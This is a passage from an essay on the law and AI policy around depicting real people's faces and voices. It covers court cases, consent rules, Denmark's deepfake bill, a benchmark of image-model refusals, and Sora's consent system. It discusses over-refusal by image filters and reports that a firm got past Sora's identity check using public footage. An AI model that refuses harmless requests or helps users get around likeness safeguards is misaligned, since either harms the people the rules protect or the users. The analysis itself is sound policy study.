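The leading American case on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that California's statute covered only a person's actual voice, but it allowed the claim under judge-made law because the advertisers had deliberately imitated a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Because the rule requires a widely known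 voice, it does not help a schoolteacher whose pupils clone hers.

A Paris court had stated the principle more broadly in 1975, in a case brought by the actor Claude Piéplu. It held that anyone may forbid an imitation of their voice that could lead people to confuse the two speakers or could otherwise harm the person imitated.

On 20 August 2025, a German regional court ruled on an AI voice used in two YouTube videos that mocked the government of the time (LG Berlin II, 2025). The channel had 190,000 subscribers, and the videos directed viewers to its owner's online shop. The published judgment omits the claimant's name, but IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning Bruce Willis’ German* (2025) identifies him as Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis.

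The YouTuber argued that he had simply picked and paid for a heroic-sounding voice that the software suggested, and that viewers would think of the film star, not the man who dubs him. The court disagreed because everyone knows that the star is not German, so a viewer who recognised the voice would assume that the dubbing actor had recorded the commentary. Comments under the videos showed that some viewers had assumed this, and a few named Lehmann. It didn't matter that other viewers had never heard of him, or that he sounds somewhat different when he speaks normally.

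The court asked whether a not insignificant part of the audience would attribute the voice to the claimant, and applied this test to software exactly as it would to a human impressionist. It rejected the satire defence because the videos did not comment on Lehmann and used his voice mainly to attract customers. The court also held the YouTuber's failure to disclose the use of AI against him, and the law firm CMS (2026) highlights this failure in its summary.

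The court awarded Lehmann €4,000, a notional licence fee of €2,000 per video, plus €1,155.80 in legal costs and interest. His agent had testified that Lehmann's fees for advertisements with pictures start at around €1,800. The award is small for a channel of that size, and one regional court's judgment does not bind other courts. But the reasoning is sensible, and it exposes a weakness in filters that look for names. The YouTuber says he never asked for Lehmann or Willis. He chose from a menu, and the company that compiled it was in a much better position to notice whose voice it included.

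Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have made a similar complaint against the company Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices under invented names. Neither is famous in the way Midler is, but in July 2025 a federal court in New York let them pursue claims under the state's privacy statute.

### What fourteen image models did

The best evidence on how image models handle recognisable people comes from *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Sony AI. The team tested fourteen models in March 2026. It used eleven proprietary models through their providers' interfaces and ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

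The benchmark covers 201 entities: celebrities, company logos and three kinds of fictional character. Each entity has nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. Three of the nine give the entity's name, as in "A depiction of Daniel Craig", and the other six describe its appearance without naming it. Celebrities account for 414 prompts, covering 46 people.

Hoag and colleagues calculated two rates for each model:

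- Refusal rate: R = (1/N) × Σ B(Pᵢ)
- Occurrence rate: G = (1/N) × Σ D(Iⱼ)

N is the number of prompts. B is 1 if the system refused prompt Pᵢ and 0 if it returned a picture. D is 1 if a separate vision model (the detector) found a recognisable celebrity, character or logo in image Iⱼ, and 0 otherwise. Both rates are divided by the total number of prompts, including refused ones. The occurrence rate would therefore be zero for a model that refused every prompt, and also for one that could not draw a recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

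The table gives results for some of the models. Its last two columns cover only short descriptions of celebrities that left out the name.

| Model | Refusals, all prompts | Recognisable content, all prompts | Refusals, unnamed celebrities | Recognisable content, unnamed celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open weights) | 0% | 44% | 0% | 15% |
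| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 1% | 6% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 1% | 20% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Average of all fourteen | 12% | 34% | 6% | 8% |

All three of Stability AI's proprietary models refused about 1% of prompts. None of the open-weight models refused any prompts when run locally, so anyone who downloads one has to add any filter themselves.

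Names made a large difference. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name. They refused nearly every prompt that named a person or a character, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. Without a name, the average refusal rate across all fourteen models was 7 to 8%. The average occurrence rate was about 50% with a name and 27 to 28% without one.

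Refusals seem to account for most of the difference between Titan's low occurrence rate and the higher rate of FLUX.1-dev, which has no filter. Titan refused half the prompts and produced recognisable content for 17% of all prompts, or about a third of those it accepted. FLUX.1-dev produced recognisable content for the same proportion of its prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompts Titan accepted were not a random sample.

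Models refused celebrity prompts less often than prompts in any other category except logos, yet celebrities had by far the lowest occurrence rate. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. They also concede that some of their descriptions were generic, which probably explains much of the low rate. For example, the short description of Craig, who is usually blond, was of a lean, rugged actor with dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw. That description fits hundreds of actors.

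Refusing to depict a person from a description that fits hundreds of people protects none of them. Some of Nano Banana's refusals in the table may well have been wrongful for this reason. Its figures are also less certain than the others because its interface reported refusals only as an "unknown" error.

The detector is another weak point. On a separate set of 14,809 human-labelled images, its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score was 71.3%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. About 46% of the labelled images contained a listed entity, so flagging every image would have given an F1 score of roughly 63%. Nobody checked the images from the main test by hand. The detector also looked for any recognisable content, so a failed portrait of Craig with a visible logo on his jacket could count as a hit.

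Even with a perfect detector, the refusal rate would not show whether a refusal was justified. Every prompt was for something recognisable, and the benchmark has no harmless prompts for comparison. The error codes don't include reasons for the refusals. A fan or a newspaper illustrator could request "A depiction of Daniel Craig", and it isn't obvious that refusing both is the right result.

### A test that a model can apply

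All 46 celebrities were well known enough for a small language model to list them, and the team uploaded no photographs. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about private people, whom name filters are most likely to miss. A filter can hold the names of several thousand actors and politicians but not of everyone alive, and a user who uploads a photograph of his neighbour doesn't need to type her name. Name filters therefore protect public figures more than private people, even though courts in all three countries tend to allow more commentary about public figures.

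A developer can settle part of this question without identifying anyone. If an uploaded photograph clearly shows a real face, people who know that person can probably recognise her, so the model can presume that she is identifiable. The same applies to a recording of a voice. Blurring the face slightly shouldn't change the answer, given what the Munich judges said about the car worker. Whether she agreed to the upload is a separate question.

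For requests without an upload, the best test combines the German audience test with the American "readily identifiable" wording. The model should check whether a fair share of the likely audience would take the result for a particular real person. A name or a unique office, such as "the current French president", is usually enough to identify someone. So is a string of details in a story, even if the user has changed the name, because the former pupil in *Die Auserwählten* was recognisable from such details. Developers who offer ready-made voices should apply the test to every voice before release.

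Context is also needed to tell whom a name refers to. Thomas Müller is a famous German footballer, but thousands of other Germans share his name, and a birthday story about somebody's uncle Thomas Müller is not about the footballer. The uncle is a real person too, but a filter that mistakes him for the footballer will apply the wrong criteria to the story.

A model that invents a face may accidentally produce one that closely resembles a real person's. To prevent this, the developer would need a searchable database of everybody's face, which would be a far greater intrusion than the occasional coincidence. The Berlin court stressed that the similarity in its case was deliberate, and it seems reasonable for developers to act on accidental matches only after someone complains.

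This test will sometimes treat an invented person as a real one. That mistake matters little if it only leads the model to consider consent, news value and the other factors, but it matters much more if the model refuses whenever it recognises a real person, as a simple name filter would.

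## Checking consent

Suppose a baker uploads a photograph of his sister, asks a video model to show her recommending his bread, and says she is happy to help. The model cannot tell from the photograph and his message whether she agreed. Hardly anyone could object to the video if she did, but without her consent he would be putting a private person into an advertisement and inventing her words, which would be unlawful in Germany, France and much of the United States once he posted it.

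A developer can copy the courts' rules on consent much more easily than their fact-finding, because a judge could read the siblings' messages and question both siblings.

### Germany: consent for a purpose

Section 22 of the KUG requires consent but no particular form. Someone who knows what a television programme is about and answers its reporter's questions on camera consents to the broadcast by doing so, unless the reporter misled them. The sister's "yes" on the telephone would therefore be enough in principle, although the baker would have to prove it if she later denied it.

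In case of doubt, German law presumes that anyone who accepted payment for posing consented. The presumption does not settle which uses the person consented to. For that, German judges borrow a rule from copyright law, under which a permission that does not list its uses covers only those that its purpose requires. The actor Paul Dahlke posed on a motor scooter for a press photographer, and the picture ended up in a scooter advertisement. The Bundesgerichtshof decided in 1956 that his consent to press pictures did not cover advertising, and that he could claim a licence fee. In 1985 it held that someone who had let a biology textbook print a nude photograph of them had not agreed to its being shown on television.

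German courts generally require a good reason for withdrawing consent, such as a serious change in the person's convictions. In 2015 the Federal Labour Court ruled against a former employee of an air-conditioning company who had signed a consent form for a promotional video and revoked his consent after leaving. The court held that employees must consent in writing, but that consent without a time limit does not automatically end with the job. The man had appeared only as one of the workforce and gave no plausible reason for changing his mind.

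The GDPR is more generous to the person whose data is processed. If a company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it at any time, and the company must be able to show that she gave it. Businesses often avoid these rules by relying on a contract with the person instead. How the two regimes fit together outside journalism is still disputed, so an AI developer should probably assume that people can withdraw consent at any time.

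### France: purpose, medium and time

French courts also require the publisher to prove consent, and they interpret consent narrowly. The Cour de cassation held in 2000 that publishing a photograph for a purpose other than the authorised one violates article 9, although it accepted in 2006 that consent can be tacit. Someone who let a magazine print her picture last year can still refuse this year. French lawyers therefore draft permissions that specify the pictures, the media, the territory and the duration.

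A broad permission can be valid. In 2008 the Cour de cassation ruled against a model who tried to get out of her contract with a stock-photo agency. The contract gave the agency extensive rights, but it set clear enough limits on duration, territory and media, and it excluded certain contexts. The court applied ordinary freedom of contract to the deal, not the stricter formalities of copyright law.

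A fixed-term permission normally binds the person until it expires. If the contract has no end date, she can terminate it with reasonable notice, because French law does not allow perpetual commitments. "She is happy to help" specifies neither a medium nor a period. A French judge might accept it for a post on the bakery's own page during the launch, but would be unlikely to accept it for a television advertisement two years later.

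### United States: signatures and very long releases

New York requires written consent for advertising, so the sister's agreement by telephone would not protect the baker from liability, though it could reduce the damages owed to her. A parent or guardian signs for a minor, and that consent can bind the child permanently. In 1983 New York's highest court held that Brooke Shields could not revoke the unlimited releases her mother had signed for photographs taken when Shields was ten.

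California's statute requires prior consent, but the consent need not be written. Under the state's judge-made right, the person depicted has to prove that she did not consent, whereas French law requires whoever used her likeness to prove consent. Californian courts also infer consent from custom. The actress Shirley Jones sued the picture agency Corbis for displaying red-carpet photographs of her for sale. A federal court ruled against her in 2011 because she had posed knowing that red-carpet photographers distribute their pictures.

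American entertainment contracts often claim a person's likeness in all media, "now known or hereafter devised", throughout the universe and for ever. Courts tend to enforce clear wording, so legislatures have started to limit it. Since January 2025 California has refused to enforce a clause in a performer's contract allowing a digital replica if all of these apply:

- the replica would replace work that the performer would otherwise have done in person
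- the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer

The pending NO FAKES Act would also protect people who had a lawyer. Under the version that the U.S. Senate committee reported in June 2026, a licence for a living adult's replica would be valid for no more than ten years, and only if it was in writing and included a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The May version had let an authorised representative sign for an adult, but the committee removed that option, so an actor's agent could not sign the licence for her.

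A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end no later than the person's eighteenth birthday. A mother's signature like the one in Shields's case therefore could not authorise new replicas once the daughter was an adult. Licences under a union agreement that addresses digital replicas would be exempt from all these requirements.

Despite the time limits, a replica already included in a picture, film or recording could stay in use on the licence's terms after the licence expired. A studio could therefore finish a film in year nine and show it indefinitely. The licensing provisions also contain no right to withdraw early. However, nobody could sell the underlying right outright during her lifetime, and her creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy.

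These terms suit a studio better than a family. The sister's spoken "yes" would not be a valid licence, and it is unclear whether it could still count as authorisation. The baker would have some protection anyway, because he would be liable only if he knew the replica was unauthorised or wilfully avoided finding out.

### Why consent to a photograph stops at the photograph

The sister let someone photograph her on holiday, and perhaps she let her brother post the picture. She knew what she was wearing and doing, and she could have asked him to delete a bad shot. She had no such control over a video that shows her praising rye bread. Under the purpose rules in Germany and France, her consent to the holiday picture does not extend to the advertisement. In New York, the baker would need a document that covers the advertisement, and he does not have one even for the holiday picture.

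In 2005, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by the head of Deutsche Telekom about a magazine photomontage that had subtly changed the proportions of his face. It held that the general personality right protects people against manipulated pictures that look like authentic photographs of them. Viewers trust photographs to show how someone really looked, and the person pictured cannot correct that impression.

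Voices raise the same problem. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors who are suing Lovo, sold voice recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. They say the buyer told Lehrman his recordings were for academic research and told Sage she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements. If so, they agreed to be recorded, but not to have their voices cloned so that strangers could make them read any text.

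Someone took a picture from the profile of the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, and turned it into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that she found it a serious intrusion to see her own face manipulated this way, in a picture she had taken herself, even if the video carried a satire label (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026).

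Photographers have always edited pictures. A professional model who signs a release expects someone to smooth her skin and replace the background, and many releases explicitly allow composites. A policy for AI models should therefore require fresh consent only when an edit changes what the person appears to do, say or endorse, and not for a colour correction. The NO FAKES Act draws a similar line for altered pictures.

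### How Sora checked

OpenAI built the best-known consent system for likenesses into its video app Sora, which it launched on 30 September 2025. To enrol, a user recorded a short video of her face and voice, following prompts meant to show that a live person was in front of the camera. The app then created a reusable version of her, which OpenAI first called a "cameo" and later a "character". She could choose whether only she, people she approved, mutual followers, or everyone could use it.

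According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a person who had enrolled could revoke access to her character at any time. She could see and delete any video containing it, including other people's unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to her appearance. OpenAI also tried to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled.

OpenAI's official policy for Sora required real people to opt in from the start, but its filters did not enforce this reliably. Users generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not enrolled, and he took the matter to the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. Performers thus got better enforcement of an existing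 rule, though people often say their protests moved Sora from opt-out to opt-in. The opt-out system applied to copyrighted characters such as cartoon heroes, whose owners initially had to object if they did not want them in users' videos. Earlier that month, chief executive Sam Altman had promised those owners more control, closer to the opt-in that already applied to people.

Enrolment also had weaknesses. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours using public footage of well-known people. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but the attack is plausible because the people with the most footage online are the easiest to fake in front of a camera.

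OpenAI later accepted much weaker evidence of consent. At launch it had restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, but by March 2026 users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone pictured had consented. The baker could have uploaded his sister's photograph and ticked a box to say she had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to uploaded photographs than to enrolled characters, and still stricter rules to pictures of children. It also put a watermark on every shared video.

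Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, but other developers face the same choice between these routes. The table covers cases where the user publishes the video.

| Evidence of consent | Germany | France | New York, for advertising | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, with use limited to approved people | Probably enough for ordinary clips; doubtful for advertising or degrading scenes | Good proof of consent, but vague on purpose and duration | Enough only if the accepted text covers advertising | Probably too vague about the intended uses |
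| Enrolment, open to everyone | Broader, but still limited by the app's purpose | Weak for anything she could not have expected | As above | Almost certainly too vague |
| Uploader's attestation | Not her consent | Not her consent | Not her written consent | Not a licence from her |

Electronic text can generally count as writing in the United States, so an online form could meet New York's requirement of written consent. The larger difficulty is that enrolment records who agreed but little about what they agreed to. Sora let people delete unwelcome videos, which is useful, but they could do so only after a video was made, and deletion does not remove copies that someone has already downloaded.

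The attestation fails as consent in all three countries because it comes from the user rather than the sister. It might still help the developer show good faith, and it would let a court blame the user for lying, but neither helps the sister much.

### Consent with conditions

Most people want finer control than a yes-or-no setting allows. Someone might let friends put her in comic videos but rule out advertisements, politics and anything involving her children. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue for permissions that allow such distinctions. They work at Sony AI and write mostly about music and other creative work, but they also cover likeness.

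Hutiri and colleagues distinguish three points at which people could exercise control: when a developer trains a model, when a user makes a request, and when someone distributes the result. Consent at training is crude because an artist must either accept all future uses of the model or stay out entirely. Once a model has learned from her work, later models can also learn from its output. They therefore propose checking consent when the user makes a request. The model would refuse by default. Software agents would compare the user's stated intent with the rights holder's conditions, and the model would proceed only if they matched. Hutiri and colleagues apply the design to music, where one track can involve several singers, a songwriter and a producer, each with different terms.

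For likeness, this resembles the French practice of limiting consent to named purposes and media, but with the check made at the moment of generation. It could also reduce wrongful refusals. A filter that blocks a singer's name also blocks her own marketing team, but a consent record could let the team through. Group photographs would need the same treatment as the music track, since one person's permission does not cover the others.

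The proposal has two weaknesses. The system checks stated intent, so a user who calls an advertisement a birthday joke would pass. It also best protects people who have registered detailed preferences. Celebrities have staff to do this, but the baker's sister will never do it. Refusing by default protects her but also blocks harmless family pictures. The proposal seems most useful for professional performers, who have many requests to sort and an income at stake.

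### Denmark's bill

Denmark had not yet changed its copyright law to protect likenesses from deepfakes when Hutiri and colleagues described it as the only country to have done so. Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, the government notified the EU of a draft, and the Commission commented on it on 3 February 2026, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. Planned start dates in March and July 2026 passed before Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. B.T. reported that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year.

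The notified version of the proposal, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would require a person's consent before anyone makes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice or other physical characteristics available to the public. The rule would cover everyone, including foreigners, and would apply even without commercial use or an intention to harm. It has an exception for satire and social criticism. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the exception in the October bill does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others.

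The notified draft is unusually precise about consent:

- It must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, through a statement or a clear affirmative act.
- The person can withdraw it at any time and in any form, but only for future publication.
- If she gave it as part of a contract, general contract law governs the consequences of withdrawal.
- Whoever publishes the imitation must prove that she consented.

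This is close to the GDPR's standard, applied to publication. It is stricter than German law on withdrawal and Californian law on proof. The baker could not rely on his sister's silence or on her having liked the holiday picture.

Under the Danish draft, an imitation is "realistic" if it is likely to be confused with the real person. According to the draft's explanatory notes, adding discreet elven ears might not remove that likelihood, and a painted portrait falls outside the rule. A clear statement that the imitation is digital would usually take it outside the rule as well. A developer could therefore make many videos lawful under the draft by adding a label that viewers cannot miss, whereas labels are no defence under the NO FAKES Act.

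According to Verfassungsblog, the Danish plan breaks with the European tradition of personality rights, which are not transferable and mainly protect against intrusions. The label "copyright" may exaggerate the break, because under the draft the rule supplements Denmark's existing personality rights, and personal characteristics are kept out of collective licensing, in which an organisation grants permission on behalf of many people. The case for putting the rule in copyright law is mostly practical. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the plan aims to give people a legal basis for takedown requests under the Digital Services Act, which must explain precisely why the content is illegal. "This is a realistic imitation of me and I did not agree" is much easier to write than an argument about reputation or privacy. However, Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture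 ministry, noted that content removed in Denmark could remain visible from other countries.

Like most likeness law, the draft covers only publication, and its explanatory notes expressly allow people to show an imitation at a private party. The model would still have to guess whether the baker's video was meant for the family or for customers.

### A ladder of evidence

A developer can rarely establish consent, but it can rank the evidence it has and require better evidence for riskier requests. OpenAI did a rough version of this when it applied stricter content rules to uploaded photographs than to enrolled characters. A fuller version might rank the evidence as follows, from strongest to weakest.

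| Evidence | What the developer can check | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Verified enrolment, plus the person's approval of this particular video | That a live person matches the face, and that she has seen the result | Realistic scenes for publication, including advertising, as she approved them |
| Verified enrolment with standing permissions | Who may use her likeness, and which subjects she has excluded | Everyday and comic scenes by the people she admitted; no advertising or invented political statements unless she allowed them |
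| A signed licence that mentions AI replicas | The wording, the expiry date and the customer's identity, but seldom the signature | The uses it lists, for a business customer who accepts responsibility |
| A user's attestation about an uploaded photograph | That someone ticked a box | Mild scenes that few people would mind, with a visible mark |
| A claim in the prompt | Nothing | Only what the model would make without consent |

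A signed licence ranks below enrolment because anyone can forge a PDF, although it may describe the permitted uses in more detail than an app's settings do. For a large advertising campaign, a careful developer would want both. People must be able to withdraw consent at every level, at least for new videos. If a person has died, the developer has to establish whether relatives or heirs can consent for her. Sexual depictions need separate rules under which an attestation isn't enough, because a false claim of consent does too much damage.

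How strictly consent is checked should depend on the harm a false claim could cause. If a user lies about his grandmother agreeing to a picture of her on the moon, she may be annoyed, but if the lie is about a video in which she asks relatives for money, they may lose their savings. A tick-box is equally unreliable in both cases, so it is enough only for the picture, where a lie would do little harm.

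The bottom row applies only when a depiction needs consent. Many depictions don't, including most political cartoons, for which none of the three countries requires the politician's permission. The model need not refuse these just because the user has no proof of consent.

The baker's request differs because he wants an advertisement in which a private person says invented words. His assurance that his sister is happy to help is too weak for that, but the model need not refuse. It could offer to show an invented customer instead, or ask that his sister enrol and approve the finished video, which will take her a few minutes if she is willing.

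## Deciding what being a public figure changes

Consent still matters when a request names a president or a film star. Courts in Germany, France and the US all accept some version of the idea that famous people have to tolerate more than others do, but they disagree about what those people have to tolerate. American law gives a film star more protection than a private person against some uses of their face. A single rule for "public figures", whether permissive or strict, will therefore lead to wrong decisions on many requests.

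### Germany: two classes of famous people

For decades, German courts divided the people whom newspapers could picture without consent into two classes, neither of which appears in the KUG. An "absolute" person of contemporary history, such as a monarch, leading politician or major star, drew attention in general because of her status or importance. A "relative" person drew attention only through one event, such as a trial, and newspapers could print her picture only in connection with that event.

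Caroline of Monaco, the eldest daughter of Prince Rainier III, spent more than ten years fighting this scheme. She held no state office, though she represented the family at events such as the Red Cross Ball. German magazines printed photographs of her riding, shopping, skiing and tripping over something at the Monte Carlo Beach Club. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the Hamburg Regional Court classed her as an absolute person, whose privacy was protected only inside her home. The Hamburg court refused to ban the first series of photographs in Germany but banned them in France, where it had to apply French law. An appeal court later lifted the French ban.

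In 1995 the Bundesgerichtshof slightly extended Caroline's privacy, holding that an absolute person could also claim privacy in a secluded place if she plainly wanted to be alone there and behaved as she would not in public. She won over pictures of her with the actor Vincent Lindon at the far end of a restaurant courtyard, but lost over the other pictures. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court strengthened her protection in pictures with her children, because the Basic Law protects the family, but otherwise upheld the scheme. The judges plausibly argued that entertainment also shapes opinions and that many people model their lives on celebrities, so the public may want to know whether a celebrity's everyday conduct fits her official image.

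The Strasbourg judges unanimously ruled against Germany in 2004. They accepted that the absolute class might suit politicians exercising official functions, but not a woman who interested the public only because of her family. They also thought the seclusion test was too vague to apply in advance, and it left Caroline to prove where she had been each time. The decisive factor was whether the pictures contributed to a debate of general interest, and the judges found that pictures of a princess at the market made no such contribution.

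One of them, Ireneu Cabral Barreto, agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He considered Caroline a public figure who had to accept photographs of her shopping, though not of her riding or playing tennis. The disagreement matters for actors and singers, who also hold no office, because on the majority's reasoning fame alone does little to justify publishing photographs of them.

### Germany since 2007: fame as one factor

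The Bundesgerichtshof responded by replacing the absolute class with a graduated protection concept, as the German government explained to the European Court of Human Rights in *Von Hannover v Germany* (2012). Under this concept, judges consider the text beside a picture as well as the picture itself. In March 2007 the German court applied it to new photographs of Caroline and her husband on holiday. It allowed one from a skiing trip because the article reported that her father was seriously ill and discussed how the family was behaving. It prohibited others because their articles were only about the holiday. The European Court approved the outcome in 2012 and listed criteria for balancing privacy against freedom of expression.

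Politicians still have to tolerate more than singers do. When Heide Simonis lost office as premier of Schleswig-Holstein in 2005, photographers followed her on a shopping trip. The Bundesgerichtshof let a newspaper print the pictures, because voters could legitimately want to see how she handled her defeat. But the court let the companion of the singer Herbert Grönemeyer stop publication of pictures of the couple out together in Rome.

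Dietrich (2020), in a doctoral thesis on this case law, *Der Bundesgerichtshof und das sog. abgestufte Schutzkonzept*, criticises the courts for requiring too little news value and for separating a picture's content from the event. The criticism seems fair for the skiing photograph, which showed nothing of the father's illness. Someone using an image model could exploit the same weakness more easily by mentioning a news story in the prompt and then asking for any picture they like.

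To judge how serious an intrusion is, German courts have long assigned it to one of three spheres:

- The intimate sphere covers sexuality and a person's innermost thoughts, and almost no public interest can justify entering it.
- The private sphere covers home, family and other parts of life that people normally keep from strangers. A strong public interest can justify entering it.
- The social sphere covers work and other dealings with the public. People usually have to accept truthful reports about it, unless the consequences for them are severe.

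Dietrich regards the spheres as only a rough aid, partly because their boundaries are hard to determine. But they may suit a model better than the rest of the German method, because a prompt usually describes the scene even when it doesn't reveal what the user will do with the picture. For example, a model can tell from the prompt that a minister at a lectern is in the social sphere and that a minister in bed with someone is outside it. However, the spheres don't account for whether a picture is false. A fake picture of the minister taking a bribe concerns only his public role, yet it could hurt him far more than a fake picture of him in his kitchen.

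### France: office matters more than celebrity

French courts never had a category of "absolute" public figures, as German courts did. Princess Caroline of Monaco told the European Court of Human Rights that publishers in France needed her agreement to print any picture not taken at an official event. She said photographers therefore took pictures of her in France and sold them to German magazines.

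In French law, holding office matters more than being well known. Officials generally have to accept pictures of themselves carrying out their public functions, but the connection with those functions must be real, as the case about Hollande's holiday at the market illustrates. The public interest can also justify publishing private facts about an official. Soon after President François Mitterrand died in January 1996, his former doctor published a book about the illness Mitterrand had concealed in office, and French courts banned it. In *Editions Plon v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a short ban but held that keeping it in force violated freedom of expression, because the public's interest in the history of Mitterrand's presidency grew over time.

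A celebrity who holds no public office keeps a full right to private life. In *Prisma Presse v. France* (2003), a magazine publisher that had lost privacy cases in France complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost again. A year later, the Court cited that decision when it ruled for Caroline, as an example of coverage that only satisfied readers' curiosity.

A policy for AI models therefore needs to treat a cartoon of a French minister at a cabinet meeting differently from a realistic scene of a French singer's marriage breaking down, even if the singer is much more famous.

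### United States: fame as a handicap in defamation law

American courts still sort people into classes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a police commissioner in Alabama sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained some errors. The Supreme Court required public officials to prove knowing or reckless falsehood, which it called "actual malice". In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures outside government, in a case brought by a university athletic director whom a magazine had accused of fixing a football game.

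For a while the Court seemed ready to decide cases by the subject of the speech instead of the status of the person. In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971), Justice William Brennan wrote for a plurality that everyone is public "to some degree" and that actual malice should be the test whenever the speech concerned a public matter. A majority rejected this in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine had called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a communist while he was representing a family whose son had been killed by a policeman. The Court treated Gertz as a private person and let states set a standard that was easier for private people to meet, provided it still required some fault. Most states now require only that the publisher was careless. American law thus returned to relying on the person's status some 30 years before German law moved away from it.

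The *Gertz* majority gave two reasons why public figures should get less protection from defamation than private individuals. Public figures can usually get the media to carry their reply, and most of them chose a public role. The first reason is much less convincing for deepfakes, because someone who sees a realistic video of a senator taking a bribe will expect the senator to deny it even if it were true.

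*Gertz* also recognised "limited-purpose" public figures, who count as public only for the particular controversy they are involved in. They resemble Germany's relative persons, except that their involvement normally has to be voluntary, whereas someone could become a relative person by witnessing an accident.

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Court held that a writer who alters someone's words does not defame him if the meaning stays materially the same. *Fakes and Deepfakes* suggests that courts may therefore protect a deepfake that is consistent with what a public figure has said. This would be a poor rule for an AI model, even if it is right for defamation. A fake speech adds a tone of voice, a facial expression and an occasion, each of which can mislead viewers even when the words are a fair paraphrase.

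### One actor, two requests

Two users might ask an image model for pictures of the same well-known film actor. A blogger wants a realistic picture of him shouting at a waiter, to illustrate a post claiming that he bullies restaurant staff. A café owner wants a picture of him smiling with one of her cups, for an advertisement.

If the blogger publishes the picture, the actor would have to prove actual malice in an American court because he is famous, while an unknown dentist in the same picture would have to prove only carelessness in most states. Malice is easier to prove here, as with the sleeping politician, because the blogger invented the scene. The blogger might reply that the actor did shout at a waiter last year and that the picture illustrates a true story.

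If the café owner publishes her advertisement, his fame helps him. Brands pay large sums to use his likeness, and he can claim that value under the right of publicity. The dentist could usually sue too, but his face has almost no market price. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750 for people in his position, which would cover little of a lawyer's fees.

German law has some of this reversal too. A star there has to tolerate more reporting than a dentist does, but doesn't have to tolerate advertising that uses their image, and a court that awards a notional licence fee will set it higher for the star. The difference is that in Germany the dentist also has a dignity claim, which doesn't depend on the market value of their image.

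The café owner needs the actor's consent in all three countries. The blogger's request depends on whether readers would mistake the picture for a photograph, and a caricature of the same scene would be much easier to defend. A model that permits "public figures" would fulfil both requests, and one that blocks the actor's name would refuse both, so neither policy is close to the law.

### What providers have tried

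OpenAI has tried several of the available rules within about four years. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, recalls asking DALL·E 2 in July 2022 for a painting of a crucified pope by Francis Bacon, which combines two of Bacon's best-known themes. He received a warning that he might lose his account after further violations. The warning didn't identify the rule he had broken, which may have concerned violence rather than the pope. But OpenAI's policy at the time also prohibited political content, a category broad enough to cover most pictures anyone would want of a head of government.

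According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before passing it to DALL·E 3 and removed the names of public figures. This avoids a refusal, but a user who asks for a named chancellor and gets a picture of someone else has still not received what he asked for.

OpenAI reversed its policy when it launched image generation in GPT-4o on 25 March 2025 (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). ChatGPT would now draw many public figures by name, and those who objected could ask OpenAI to stop. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called this much more permissive than the rule for DALL·E. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough", so it let anyone the model could depict opt out. She also argued that developers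 tend to overlook the value of the harmless jokes and pictures that a broad ban prevents.

The opt-out doesn't require deciding who is a public figure, but it matters only for people who appear in the training data often enough for the model to draw them from their name. For everyone else, the relevant rule was the one on uploads in OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), which prohibited editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent. A satirist could therefore generate an image of the president from scratch but could not add a clown's nose to a press photograph of him without his consent.

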